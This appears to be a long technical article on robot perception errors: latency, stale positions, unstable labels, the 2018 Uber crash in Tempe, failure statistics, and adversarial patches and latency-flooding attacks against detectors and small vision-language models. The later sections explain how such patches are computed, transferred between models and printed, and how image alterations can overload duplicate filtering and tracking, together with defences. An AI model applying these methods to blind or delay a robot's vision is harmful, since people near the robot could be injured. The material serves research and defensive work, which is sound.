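In another test, a robot failed more often when its computer was slower. *Offload or Overload* (2026) describes a model that generates a robot's motion in short chunks. The robot completed its task 80 percent of the time when generating a chunk took 60 or 144 milliseconds, and 30 percent of the time when it took 440 milliseconds. The study attributes the drop to the delay.

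### Old positions

Song and Bai's robot took 5.8 seconds on average to complete a pick. At that speed, if a robot detects a mug once, plans for 3 seconds and then picks it up without looking again, the detected position is about 9 seconds old when the movement ends. In an example from *ProAct-VLM* (2026), someone removes a stand while a robot is bringing a cup to it. The robot may still release the cup at the planned coordinates, where nothing now supports it.

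Many systems check the result only after an action has failed, which is too late to protect an object such as a cup. Song and Bai's robot checks the affected area after each push and updates the obstacle's position before it continues. It completed 44 of 50 tasks, but in some of the failures it touched an obstacle while passing because the obstacle hadn't moved far enough.

Software often smooths positions over time to remove jitter, and this adds another delay. Basit and Shafique's robot uses exponential smoothing with a factor of 0.3. In the usual form of this method,

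new estimate = 0.3 × new measurement + 0.7 × old estimate.

If the bottle suddenly moves by 40 cm, the estimate moves by only 12 cm after the next detection. It takes seven detections to cover 90 percent of the distance, which is about 1.5 seconds at 4.74 detections a second. If the robot loses sight of the target, it keeps the last estimate for up to 30 seconds. An old estimate does little harm here, because it only helps to decide how often the detector runs. But if an arm reached for a position that was 30 seconds old, a person's hand could easily be there by then.

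Without smoothing, position errors can look like movement. *Never Look Back* (Chaudhari, Paul and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a system that uses YOLO-World to keep track of household objects in video from a wearable camera. Half of the real moves were shorter than 0.8 m, while 5 percent of the position errors were larger than 0.84 m, so no distance limit could separate the two. Counting every shift of more than 0.3 m as a move roughly doubled the number of moves.

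Keeping the 0.3 m limit but requiring three displaced observations in a row worked better, although the system may then miss a brief move. At 4.74 detections a second, three observations take about 0.6 seconds, so this rule is better suited to recording where the mugs are than to watching for moving hands.

A slow model's advice can remain useful after its coordinates are out of date. In *Slow Brain, Fast Planner*, Peng, He and colleagues (2026) studied a robot that drives along pavements. A fast planner proposes new paths 5 to 20 times a second, and a vision-language model picks one of them. The nine models they tested had median response times of 1.7 to 22 seconds, so the chosen path is out of date by the time the answer arrives. In simulation, the success rate fell sharply at delays above 2 seconds if the robot simply followed the old path.

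Peng and colleagues instead give a bonus to whichever current path most resembles the old choice. The bonus shrinks as the advice ages, following exp(−age/τ), where τ is typically 3 to 5 seconds. With τ = 4 seconds, advice keeps 61 percent of its original weight after 2 seconds and 29 percent after 5 seconds. The success rate stayed above 80 percent with delays of up to 5 seconds. A kitchen robot could similarly use the language model to choose the mug and the latest detection to locate it.

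### Flickering labels and lost tracks

To predict where a hand is going, a robot has to recognise it as the same object from one image to the next. It links these detections in a record called a track. It then calculates the hand's speed by dividing the change in position between two detections by the time between them.

Detections flicker when the score hovers around the confidence threshold. If a hand's score varies between 0.55 and 0.65 and the threshold is 0.60, the hand keeps appearing on the object list and vanishing. Using a lower threshold for dropping an object than for adding it can remedy this. Basit and Shafique apply this idea to the detector's speed. Their robot switches to its highest rate when the target scores at least 0.25 and switches back only after five results below 0.20. The same rule would steady an object list, but at 4.74 detections a second, waiting for five low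 results would also keep a mug on the list for about a second after somebody took it away.

A flickering label can be worse than a flickering box. Suppose a hand is 40 cm from the gripper and approaches at 1 m per second, and the detector labels it "hand", "cloth" and "hand" in successive images 0.2 seconds apart. If the tracking software starts a new track whenever the label changes, it never has two positions for the same object and can't calculate a speed. If it then assumes the object is standing still, the hand appears to be at a safe distance at 40 cm and again at 20 cm, only 0.2 seconds before it reaches the gripper.

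A name can also switch from one object to another. Liu and colleagues' software numbers objects of the same kind from left to right, so "cup2" is the middle one of three. If the detector missed the left-hand cup in a later image, "cup2" would become the cup on the right. A plan made before the miss would then send the gripper to the wrong cup, even though every label and position in the list was correct.

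Tracks also end when something hides the object, often the robot's own arm. The software therefore needs a time limit for keeping a hidden object's last known position. The limit should be fairly short for a mug, because reaching for an old position is pointless and possibly dangerous, but longer for a hand, because a hand that disappears behind the arm is probably still there.

### The crash in Tempe

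In 2018, changing object labels in a car's detection system contributed to a death. The system used no language model, and its labels came from radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) rather than from a camera-based detector such as YOLO. The case is relevant because investigators documented, to a tenth of a second, how the unstable labels affected the decision to brake.

On the evening of 18 March, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

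| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
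| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until the end. But whenever the software changed her label, it ignored her earlier positions and predicted her path only from how objects in the new category usually move. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane and that an object labelled "other" would stay still. The software never labelled her a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

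The lost time left the car too little room to stop. The software limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and the rate at which braking could build up to 5 metres per second cubed. Within those limits, stopping from 44.6 miles per hour takes about 42 metres. The car could still have stopped 2.6 seconds before the impact, when the label changed to "bicycle" and the car was roughly 50 metres away. By the time the software recognised the danger, 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was a little over 20 metres away.

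Uber was concerned about false alarms, so it designed the software to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to react. After that second, the braking the software was permitted to use could no longer prevent the collision, and it was not designed to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the impact. The car hit the woman at 39 miles per hour.

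The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, because she was looking at her phone, as the probable cause, rather than the labels. It listed Uber's poor safety culture among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its emergency braking active. The car avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three.

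After the crash, Uber changed its software to brake as hard as its limits allow even if it can't avoid the collision, and to keep an object's earlier positions when the label changes. A kitchen robot can track objects the same way if it matches detections by position and appearance and treats the label as a property that may change. The robot could then measure the approaching hand's speed after two images, whether the detector labelled it a hand or a cloth.

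## How many robot failures begin with perception?

The crash in Tempe and the apple that hit the edge of the oven show how perception errors can make a robot's movement fail, but not how often this happens. To estimate the frequency, some researchers run a robot many times and label the cause of each failure. Others give the robot perfect detections and measure how many more trials succeed.

The two methods can give different answers for the same robot. Suppose the kitchen robot tries to pick up a mug 100 times (the figures are invented). The detector misses the mug in 20 trials, and in the other 80 the gripper drops it half the time, so the robot succeeds 40 times and fails 60 times. Labelling attributes 20 of the 60 failures, or 33 percent, to the detector. With perfect detections, the arm would reach for the mug in all 100 trials and drop it in 50, so only 10 of the 60 failures would disappear:

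share of failures removed = (success with perfect detections − ordinary success) ÷ (1 − ordinary success) = (0.50 − 0.40) ÷ 0.60 = 17 percent.

The figure is lower because the gripper would have dropped half of the missed mugs anyway. If a better gripper dropped only one mug in ten, the robot would succeed 72 times with the same detector and 90 times with perfect detections. Perfect detections would then remove 64 percent of the failures.

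### Labelling failed trials

*BINDER* (Cho, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed count of failures. Its wheeled robot uses GPT-5 as its planner and OWL-ViT to locate objects on the way. In 120 office trials, the robot had to carry one to three objects to their places while the researchers moved objects and containers around. It failed in 26 of the trials.

Six of the failures occurred before the robot could attempt a grasp. The researchers stopped four runs by hand just before a possible collision, and in two the robot went to the wrong place or found no target there. Another 12 occurred during grasping: the detector did not find the object in three, the software found no workable grasp in two, the robot hit something in three, the grasp failed in two and the object fell in two. The last eight occurred during placing: five objects ended up off centre, two fell and one collided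 with something.

Undetected objects therefore account for 3 of the 12 grasping failures and 3 of all 26 failures (12 percent). With so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval is about 2 to 30 percent. But a wrong position estimate could also explain the two runs that ended without the target, the missing or failed grasps, the off-centre placements and the collisions. The labels don't show how many of these failures had that cause. If all of them did, perception would account for 18 of the 26 failures, or 69 percent.

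In *UniManip* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026), 40 percent of trials on the hardest tasks failed. Failed grasps made up 16 of those 40 percentage points, motion errors 10, collisions while grasping 5, wrong objects 5 and bad placements 4. Choosing the wrong object, such as a cup instead of a mug, looks like a perception error. *UniManip* also traces most of the failed grasps to poor depth measurements, often of transparent or reflective objects such as plastic bottles. Counting the failed grasps as well as the wrong objects raises perception's share of the failures from about 13 percent to as much as 53 percent.

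Some motion errors may also begin with perception. They often happened because the mobile base stopped slightly outside the arm's best range. The base estimates its distance to the target from a YOLOE bounding box and the depth readings inside it, so a bad reading could make it stop in the wrong place.

Wang, Fermoselle and colleagues (2026) labeled failures by cause from the start in *CuriousBot*, a study of a four-legged robot that opens drawers, pushes boxes and lifts cloths to look for hidden objects. YOLO-World finds the objects, and GPT-4o plans from a text description of them. The robot succeeded in 41 of 50 trials (82 percent), and the researchers divided the nine failures into perception, decision and action failures. A failure counts as a decision failure only if the description of the scene was correct, and as an action failure only if the plan was correct too. Perception failures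 came mainly from the detector and from errors in the robot's estimate of its own position, so a better detector would fix only some of them. With only nine failures, moving one to another category changes the shares of both categories by 11 percentage points.

*ANCHOR* (Jiang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports 60 trials in which a four-legged robot with an arm had to find an object, grasp it and put it in a container. The robot succeeded in 71.7 percent of them. The paper names two main kinds of remaining failure, both perceptual: the vision-language model confuses similar-looking objects, and the depth camera gives wrong depth readings on reflective surfaces. It does not give counts for either.

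| Robot | Success | Failures attributed to perception | Other failures that a perception error could explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| BINDER | 78% of 120 trials | 3 of 26 (object not detected) | up to 15 of 26 |
| UniManip, hardest tasks | 60% | 5 of every 40 (wrong object) | 16 of every 40 (failed grasps), plus some motion errors |
| CuriousBot | 82% of 50 trials | detector errors and errors in the robot's own position | few, because the labels separate causes |
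| ANCHOR | 71.7% of 60 trials | confused objects and depth errors, the two main kinds | failed searches and grasps |

Newer language models still often fail to locate objects precisely. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (November 2026) compared thirteen models, and even the best at this skill, GPT-6.1 Sol, had a failure rate of 31.5 percent.

### Giving the robot perfect detections

A simulator records where every object is, so researchers can give the robot the true boxes. *SPOC* (Ehsani, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a robot that learned household tasks by imitating shortest paths through simulated homes. The ordinary version received only the instruction and the images from two cameras, while the other also received the position and area of the target's true box in each image. The table shows success rates in percent, without and with the true boxes.

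| Task | 15 kinds of object | 863 kinds of object |
|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 55.0 → 85.0 | 33.7 → 83.9 |
| Pick up an object in view | 90.1 → 91.2 | 75.1 → 78.0 |
| Find an object and pick it up | 14.0 → 47.3 | 10.6 → 48.6 |
| Visit every room | 40.5 → 36.7 | 35.0 → 42.0 |
| Average | 49.9 → 65.0 | 38.6 → 63.1 |

On average, true boxes removed 30 percent of the failures with 15 kinds of object and 40 percent with 863. For the task of finding an object, they removed 67 and 76 percent, respectively. Visiting every room involves no target object, so the changes in that row roughly indicate how much the results vary for other reasons.

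SPOC is closer to a VLA than to a modular robot, and its ordinary version has no separate detector. These gains therefore come from adding a perfect detector. Perfecting an existing one would probably help less, so the gains don't measure how much harm a faulty detector does.

A small test on a real robot suggests that the difference matters. Ehsani and colleagues replaced the true boxes with those from DETIC, an ordinary open-vocabulary detector. The robot found its target in 83.3 percent of trials with DETIC, compared with 50.0 percent without a detector. The result with DETIC was close to the 85.0 percent success rate in simulation with true boxes.

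The same test shows that counting only completed pickups can hide the benefit of better detection when the gripper is weak. When the robot had to pick up an object in view, DETIC increased the share of trials in which the gripper got close enough to the object, from 66.7 to 86.7 percent, but the share of completed pickups stayed at 46.7 percent.

Accurate positions are also not enough for a good grasp. *EMMOE* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gave the robot's movement skills the true positions of their targets in a simulated benchmark. The best planner still completed only 30.3 percent of the runs, and the skill for picking things up succeeded in 22.5 percent of its attempts. Failed grasps on a real robot may therefore have causes other than a bad depth reading.

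Researchers can also keep the detector and improve the rest of the robot. Jiang and colleagues compared ANCHOR with an adapted version of an older robot, OK-Robot, using the same perception software in both. Unlike the adapted OK-Robot, ANCHOR moved its base to a spot from which the arm could work and tried again after a failure. Success rose from 53.3 to 71.7 percent, which removed 39 percent of the failures. Jiang and colleagues conclude that poor coordination between driving and grasping was a bigger problem than perception when the robot had to travel to its target.

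That conclusion is reasonable but not certain. Trying again includes looking at the object again, so some of the rescued trials may have begun with a perception error. Both robots also had a 70.0 percent success rate at finding the object, ANCHOR's lowest rate for any stage. Once better positioning has removed other failures, perception will account for a larger share of the remaining failures, as it did when the invented robot got a better gripper.

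### Why the shares differ

Many failure labels record where a trial stopped, which may be well after it went wrong. *OK-Robot* (2024), the study of the original robot, labels failed trials as navigation, manipulation or placing failures. It lists a translucent grey cup twice, once as a navigation failure and once as a manipulation failure. The translucent material could have caused a perception error in both trials, but the labels don't show whether it did.

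A failed trial usually gets one label even when several things went wrong. Suppose a mug slips because its calculated position is off by 8 mm and the gripper's pads are worn. The gripper might have coped with either problem alone. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) recommends recording a primary cause, and would classify a slipping gripper as an execution failure if the model's prediction was correct. This rule works only if somebody checks the prediction. An engineer who saw the mug slip would blame the gripper unless they also compared the mug's calculated and actual positions, in which case they might blame the camera.

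An error label can also combine two causes. The most common error in the failed runs of EMMOE's off-the-shelf planners was a target that was missing from the scene or that the movement software could not recognise. The fault lies with the planner if it invented the object, and with perception if the object was there.

Failure counts also depend on when failures are recorded. Liu and colleagues counted UniManip's failures before the robot tried to recover, whereas BINDER's count includes only the failures its recovery system did not prevent. Robots that check each step and replan, as COME-Robot does with GPT-4V, can turn a detection error into a delay, which would not appear in a count of failed trials.

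The choice of objects may have the largest effect. CuriousBot's tests used 12 categories of object and ANCHOR's used five. Researchers have a practical reason to choose objects that their detector can recognize, because they can't test a robot's grasp if it never finds its target. In SPOC, true boxes raised the success rate for finding an object by 30 percentage points with 15 categories and by 50 points with 863. A home contains far more than a dozen kinds of object, so perception probably causes a larger share of failures there than in most laboratory tests.

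For these reasons, no single percentage describes robots in general. In the two studies that give numbers, missing an object or detecting the wrong one explains roughly an eighth of the failures, while errors in position and depth may explain several times as many. An engineer who wants a robot to complete more tasks should therefore check the depth camera before replacing the detector.

### Finished tasks and injured people

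All these studies count unfinished tasks, which is a poor measure of danger. A trial fails if the kitchen robot overlooks a mug, even though nobody gets hurt, but it can count as a success if the robot clears both mugs and hits the person's hand on the way.

In UniManip, Liu and colleagues tested a robot arm on nine tasks, with and without a motion planner that keeps it at least 5 cm from obstacles. The planner reduced collisions with the edges of objects from 38.9 to 5.6 percent, but the success rate barely changed, from 52 to 51 percent. The success rate alone would not have revealed the planner's benefit.

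In BINDER's trials, the four runs that the researchers stopped by hand count as navigation failures, as do runs in which the robot failed to reach the target. A robot working alone in a kitchen would have nobody to stop it. The stopped runs and the four actual collisions make up 8 of the 26 failures. The count does not show whether the robot also bumped into something during any of the 94 successful trials.

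Perception errors could cause a small share of failed tasks but most injuries. Task failures depend mainly on whether the robot finds and handles its target, while injuries often involve something not mentioned in the instruction. SPOC's test with perfect detections used ground-truth boxes only for the target, so it did not measure what happens when a robot overlooks a person.

At a threshold of 0.70, the hypothetical detector from the earlier example misses a hand in 8 of every 100 scenes. If each scene is one job and the arm's path crosses the missed hand in a quarter of those 8 scenes, the robot hits someone in 2 of every 100 jobs. It may still finish both jobs, and a breakdown of failed jobs would then omit them.

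To measure this risk, researchers would have to place dummy hands near the robot and record every contact, including those in successful trials. They would also need many more trials. A robot that injured somebody in 2.5 percent of its jobs, or about once every four days at ten jobs a day, would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 120 jobs without an injury, since (1 − 0.025)¹²⁰ ≈ 0.05.

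## Can a printed pattern or altered image defeat the detector?

People can also cause detection errors on purpose. The best-known method is an adversarial patch, a printed pattern computed to make a vision model fail. Someone could wear one on an apron, stick it on a mug or leave it on the table. An attacker who can access the data sent from the camera to the detector can instead alter the image, often too slightly for a person to notice.

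### How a pattern lowers a score

A detector computes its scores from pixel values, so software can calculate how a small change to any pixel would raise or lower the score for "person". To make a patch, the software pastes a pattern onto photographs of people, reads the detector's score and adjusts the pattern so that the score falls. It repeats this over many photographs, rotating and brightening the pattern, until one pattern also lowers the score for people and views that were not in the photographs. The software must also use only colours that a printer can reproduce.

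To hide an object, a pattern only has to lower the object's score below the confidence threshold. With the threshold at 0.25, a pattern on the sleeve hides the hand in the kitchen example (0.62) if it lowers the score by 0.38, while hiding the left-hand mug (0.91) takes a drop of 0.67. Objects that already have low scores are easier to hide.

Computing the patch requires full access to the model, so this is called a white-box attack. Attackers can get that access to the standard YOLO models because anyone can download them. If a company has trained its own version and keeps it secret, an attacker can compute a patch on a different detector and hope that it also works on the company's model.

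### The stop signs of 2018

Early physical attacks fooled classifiers, which give one label to a whole image. Detectors were harder to fool. YOLOv2 divided the image into 361 cells with five boxes each, so an attack had to keep the object's score low in all 1,805 boxes. The object also moved from cell to cell as the camera approached.

In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) made the YOLOv2 detector miss stop signs by covering them with an altered poster or adding stickers that looked like graffiti. In laboratory video, YOLOv2 missed the sign in about 85 percent of frames with either method. Outdoors, it missed the sign in 72.5 percent of frames with the poster and 63.5 percent with the stickers.

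The poster also worked on Faster R-CNN, a detector of a different design that was not used to make it. Faster R-CNN missed the sign in 85.9 percent of the laboratory frames but only 40.2 percent of the outdoor ones. In a preliminary experiment, other stickers made YOLOv2 detect stop signs that did not exist.

### Eleven models and one person per picture

YOLOv2 is long out of date. In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness* (October 2026), Liang, Luo and Yuan compared eleven newer models: six detectors and five small VLMs with 1.3 to 3.1 billion parameters. They computed a separate patch for each model from 1,324 photographs and tested it on 331 others. Every photograph showed exactly one person, because a VLM usually returns a single box, and with several people it would be unclear which one the box was for.

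The patch was a square centered on the person, with sides half as long as the shorter side of the person's box. If the box is 200 pixels wide and 500 high, the patch covers 100 × 100 pixels, a tenth of the box, and leaves the head and limbs visible.

Any square that size hides part of the person, so a model might fail even if the pattern did nothing. The researchers therefore also tested each photograph with a plain gray square, and counted only the photographs in which the model still found the person:

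conditional attack success = failures with the patch ÷ photographs that passed the gray-square test.

Suppose a model finds the person in 300 of the 331 photographs with the gray square, and the patch makes it fail on 165 of those 300. The patch's conditional attack success is 165 ÷ 300, or 55 percent. If the model also fails on the other 31 photographs with the patch, a simple count gives 196 ÷ 331, or 59 percent, which wrongly includes 31 failures that the gray square also causes.

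The model fails when no box overlaps the person with an IoU of at least 0.5. It may return no box, put a box on the patch, or put a box somewhere else. The last two columns show results for 999 photographs of pedestrians taken from a moving vehicle. The researchers did not use these photographs to compute the patches. All figures are percentages of the photographs that passed the gray-square test.

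| Model | All failures | No box | Box on the patch | Box elsewhere | Street: all failures | Street: no box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11s | 78.3 | 72.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 86.1 | 81.5 |
| YOLO26s | 65.3 | 62.2 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 38.7 | 31.0 |
| RT-DETRv2 | 61.9 | 53.5 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 80.4 | 61.2 |
| YOLO-World | 18.2 | 15.6 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 25.3 | 22.4 |
| Grounding DINO Tiny | 63.6 | 49.4 | 3.4 | 10.8 | 62.1 | 8.8 |
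| Grounding DINO Base | 54.9 | 29.9 | 10.7 | 14.3 | 40.2 | 1.4 |
| InternVL3-2B | 57.7 | 56.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 4.6 |
| PaliGemma 2-3B | 55.2 | 53.4 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 15.4 | 8.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 20.1 | 0.0 | 1.5 | 18.7 | 39.7 | 0.0 |
| LFM2.5-VL-3B | 14.3 | 0.0 | 5.2 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 |
| MiniCPM-V 4.6 | 9.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 8.1 | 9.6 | 0.0 |

The last five rows are the VLMs. Their failure rates range from 9.2 to 57.7 percent, compared with 18.2 to 78.3 percent for the detectors, so replacing a detector with a small VLM may help or hurt, depending on the models. YOLO-World was the hardest detector to defeat with a patch, even though strong blur and noise nearly disabled it in the tests by Chhipa and colleagues. Grounding DINO did better than YOLO-World under blur but worse against patches, so how well a detector handles degraded images is evidently a poor guide to how well it resists patches.

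The way a model produces its boxes largely explains how it fails. The patch can remove a YOLO detector's box by lowering its score far enough. InternVL3 and PaliGemma output a special marker before each box, and the patch can remove the box by suppressing that marker. The other three VLMs write coordinates as ordinary text. They nearly always produce a box, and the patch can only move it.

This pattern only partly held in the street pictures. Grounding DINO Tiny failed about as often as before, but the share of photographs in which it returned no box fell from 49.4 to 8.8 percent, and most of its failures were now boxes in the wrong place. The YOLO detectors still mostly returned no box.

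### What the comparison leaves open

Liang and colleagues had full access to every model. They designed the patches to be printable but pasted them in digitally, and did not print or photograph any. The rates therefore describe a well-informed attacker under favourable conditions. They are not upper limits, because a low rate shows only that one computed pattern worked badly on a model, and a different method might find a better one.

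The wording of the prompt also changed the VLMs' results. MiniCPM-V failed on 9.2 percent of the photographs with the prompt used to compute its patch, which began "Locate the person". It failed on 42.7 percent with the same patch and a prompt beginning "Identify the person". InternVL3's failure rate fell from 57.7 to 28.0 percent with another phrasing. The ranking of the VLMs is therefore less certain than it appears in the table.

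The choice of threshold mattered at least as much for some detectors. The researchers used 0.5 for detectors with a fixed list of classes and 0.3 for open-vocabulary ones. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 reduced Grounding DINO Tiny's failure rate from 63.6 to 4.5 percent, because the patch had lowered the person's score, but usually not below 0.1. The same change reduced the rate only from 65.3 to 40.7 percent for YOLO26s and from 78.3 to 67.2 percent for YOLO11s.

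This is another reason to give the software that watches for people a lower threshold than the software that chooses what to grasp. But the experiment did not count false detections, so it doesn't show how often a robot with a threshold of 0.1 would stop when no one was there.

The photographs also show all or most of each person's body. A camera above a kitchen table may see only a forearm, which has less room for a patch but also gives the detector less to recognise. The comparison does not show which of these two differences matters more.

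### Is a missing box easier to notice?

Liang and colleagues argue that a missing box is the least dangerous of the three failures, because other software can detect it, whereas a well-formed box in the wrong place looks like a correct detection. This is true if the robot expects a person to be there. If the owner says "give me the mug" and the detector finds nobody, the planner has no destination for the mug, so it can stop and ask.

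If the detector misses somebody the robot does not expect, such as a person in a patterned apron who walks up to the table, the robot has no evidence against its plan. In the experiment, the researchers could tell that a box was missing because they knew every photograph contained a person.

For a layer that detects people, a misplaced box can be better than none. An arm that stops whenever the detector reports a person anywhere in view will still stop if the box is in the wrong place, but an arm that only keeps out of a zone around the box may leave the person unprotected.

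A box around only the patch falls between these cases. If a person's torso is 50 cm wide and the patch is 25 cm wide, the box gives roughly the right position, and a depth camera still measures the right distance. But the box leaves out 12.5 cm of torso on each side and both arms, and in a kitchen the hands are usually what the robot might hit.

Some of the boxes "elsewhere" also partly overlap the person. A box that exactly fits the upper 45 percent of a person has an IoU of 0.45 and counts as a failure, but a robot that gave the box a wide margin might well avoid hitting the person.

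Tracking software can catch one kind of missed detection. If the detector found the person before the patch came into view, the software can keep the person's last known position and treat the sudden disappearance as a warning. This doesn't help if the person arrives wearing the patch, because the software never starts tracking them.

### Printed patches

Printing changes colours, and a real camera adds glare, blur and perspective. Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, had volunteers wear a printed patch 24 cm square. They tested it at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres from the camera, facing it directly and turned 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each of the nine combinations.

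The patch hid people most reliably at 1 to 1.5 metres and from the front, and it kept some of its effect at 30 degrees. These distances are typical for a robot at a kitchen table, though short for a street camera. The test did not include greater distances or sharper angles, so it doesn't show how well the patch hides a person who walks around the room. Twenty trials also leave a wide margin of error. A patch that works 86 percent of the time has about a 5 percent chance of succeeding in all twenty.

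*Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, a 2026 study of attacks without access to the model, includes a smaller test on bottles, which a robot might have to fetch. It shows four photographs of bottles carrying a printed patch. Without the patch, YOLOv5 recognised a bottle with a confidence above 0.90. The table shows its top result with the patch.

| Bottle and view | Distance | Top result | Error |
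|---|---|---|---|
| Original bottle, from the front | 40 cm | chair, 0.59 | wrong label |
| Original bottle, tilted by 10 degrees | 50 cm | TV monitor, 0.35 | wrong label |
| Another bottle | 54 cm | bottle, 0.41 | misplaced box |
| A third bottle | 54 cm | bottle, 0.81 | misplaced box |

A robot with a grasping threshold of 0.70 would discard the first three results and leave those bottles alone, but it would accept the last one and reach for the wrong place. Four photographs are too few to establish how often this happens, but they show that one printed pattern can produce different errors on different bottles, and that a high threshold doesn't catch all of them.

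### Models the attacker cannot inspect

Yan and colleagues also tested whether a patch computed on one detector works on others. They used eight detectors, including YOLO versions from YOLOv2 to YOLOv9, and scaled the scores so that each detector got 100 on unaltered pictures. Digitally adding patches to a set of pedestrian photographs lowered the score to below 45 for every pairing of detectors.

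Patches computed on YOLOv8 or YOLOv9 lowered the same model's score to about 7. When the researchers tested each patch on the other model, the scores were 12 and 26. Keeping the exact model secret therefore gave little protection if the attacker had a similar one. These scores compare patched people with unpatched ones, so part of the drop comes from the patch covering the person. The gray-square test in the October comparison would have excluded that effect.

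*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports similar results for driving. Patches computed on two detectors at once also worked on other detectors, and they remained effective when the researchers printed and filmed them in real scenes.

Patches made to fool earlier detectors can fail against later ones. Liang and colleagues included photographs of people wearing T-shirts printed with patterns that other researchers had computed to fool earlier detectors. The eleven models found 95 to 100 percent of these people when no new patch was added. With new patches, YOLO11s and YOLO26s missed every person in those photographs who had passed the gray-square test.

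The two findings are compatible. Yan and colleagues designed their patches to affect several stages of a detector, partly so that they would also work on other detectors, while the T-shirts targeted particular older models. Updating a robot's detector may make an old print harmless, but somebody could still download the new version and compute another print to use against it.

### Making the detector late

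An altered image can also delay the detector without hiding anything. Non-maximum suppression, the duplicate filter in many YOLO versions, compares candidate boxes with one another. With n candidates, the number of possible pairs is

n × (n − 1) ÷ 2.

An ordinary picture may have 28 candidates, which form 378 pairs, while a picture altered to produce 24,000 candidates has about 288 million pairs. The extra time is negligible up to several thousand candidates, then grows roughly with the square of their number.

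*Overload* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) measured this with YOLOv5 on a Jetson NX, another of Nvidia's small computers. The altered pictures raised the average time per image from 23 to 230 milliseconds. A hand moving at 1 metre per second covers 2.3 cm in the shorter time and 23 cm in the longer one. On a data-centre graphics card, the time rose only from 16 to 54 milliseconds.

The attack does not need to alter every image. With a quarter of them altered, the average time per image was already 81 milliseconds. But the researchers had full access to the model and changed the image data directly. An attacker with that much control over a robot's camera could instead substitute an old image of an empty table, which would be simpler and probably more dangerous.

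Some attacks work from outside the robot. *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes one that projects patterns into the scene, which the detector mistakes for large numbers of objects. The attack's developers report an average delay of 2.5 seconds and collisions in 97 percent of runs in a driving simulator.

The survey also gives reasons to doubt that such delays are typical. EVADE, an independent re-evaluation, found that many published attacks depend on unusual software settings. Newer YOLO versions pass fewer candidates to the duplicate filter (at most 8,000 in YOLOv8, versus 25,000 in YOLOv5). EVADE concluded that when the filter runs on a graphics processor, an attack cannot produce enough candidates to keep it busy for even 100 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues measured more than that on the Jetson, so the delay evidently depends on the hardware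 and software, and an engineer has to measure it on the robot's own computer.

### Defending against the delay

A simple defence is to limit the number of candidates, but Gu and colleagues point out that the limit has to apply before the slow step, the duplicate filter. A common YOLO setting instead limits how many detections the filter outputs, by default to 300. This reduces the work for software that uses the detections, but the filter has already made all its comparisons. Limiting the number of candidates that enter the filter saves time, though too strict a limit may remove real objects.

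Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can't Slow me Down*, instead trained the detector to resist the attack. They noticed that false candidates appear first in the background, where smaller pixel changes can create them. They therefore added images altered mostly in the background to the training data, so that the network learned not to detect false objects there. On a Jetson Orin NX, this raised the detector's speed under attack from 13 to 43 images a second.

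The retrained detectors were less accurate on ordinary pictures. The table shows average precision at an IoU of 0.5 for two models on clean images and under the attack by Chen and colleagues.

| Model and images | Clean, original | Clean, retrained | Attacked, original | Attacked, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, COCO | 51.3 | 43.6 | 7.9 | 36.7 |
| YOLOv5s, driving scenes | 50.7 | 34.6 | 4.7 | 26.5 |
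| YOLOv8s, COCO | 57.7 | 45.7 | 20.1 | 42.0 |
| YOLOv8s, driving scenes | 53.4 | 39.3 | 5.7 | 36.0 |

With this defence, YOLOv5s lost 16 points of accuracy on clean images of the driving scenes. A robot using it would have that lower accuracy even if nobody ever attacked it. If the detector misses more people as a result, the defence could cause more injuries than it prevents.

### Detectors without duplicate removal

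YOLO26 skips the duplicate filter by default, so attacks that slow down the filter don't work. Turning the filter on improves accuracy slightly but makes the detector vulnerable to these attacks.

An altered image can slow the rest of the robot's software even when it barely affects the detector's speed. *TrackFlood* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) altered images so that YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR reported many objects that weren't there. On a Jetson AGX Orin, the detectors' own running time changed by no more than 1 percent. The delay occurred in the tracking software, which compares each new detection with each object it is already following.

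In one street scene, YOLO26 reported 40 objects instead of 7. The number of tracks in that video rose from about 4 to between 10 and 17, because the software keeps following an object for a while after it disappears. The software compares each reported object with each track, so the number of comparisons per image can rise from 4 × 7 = 28 to 17 × 40 = 680.

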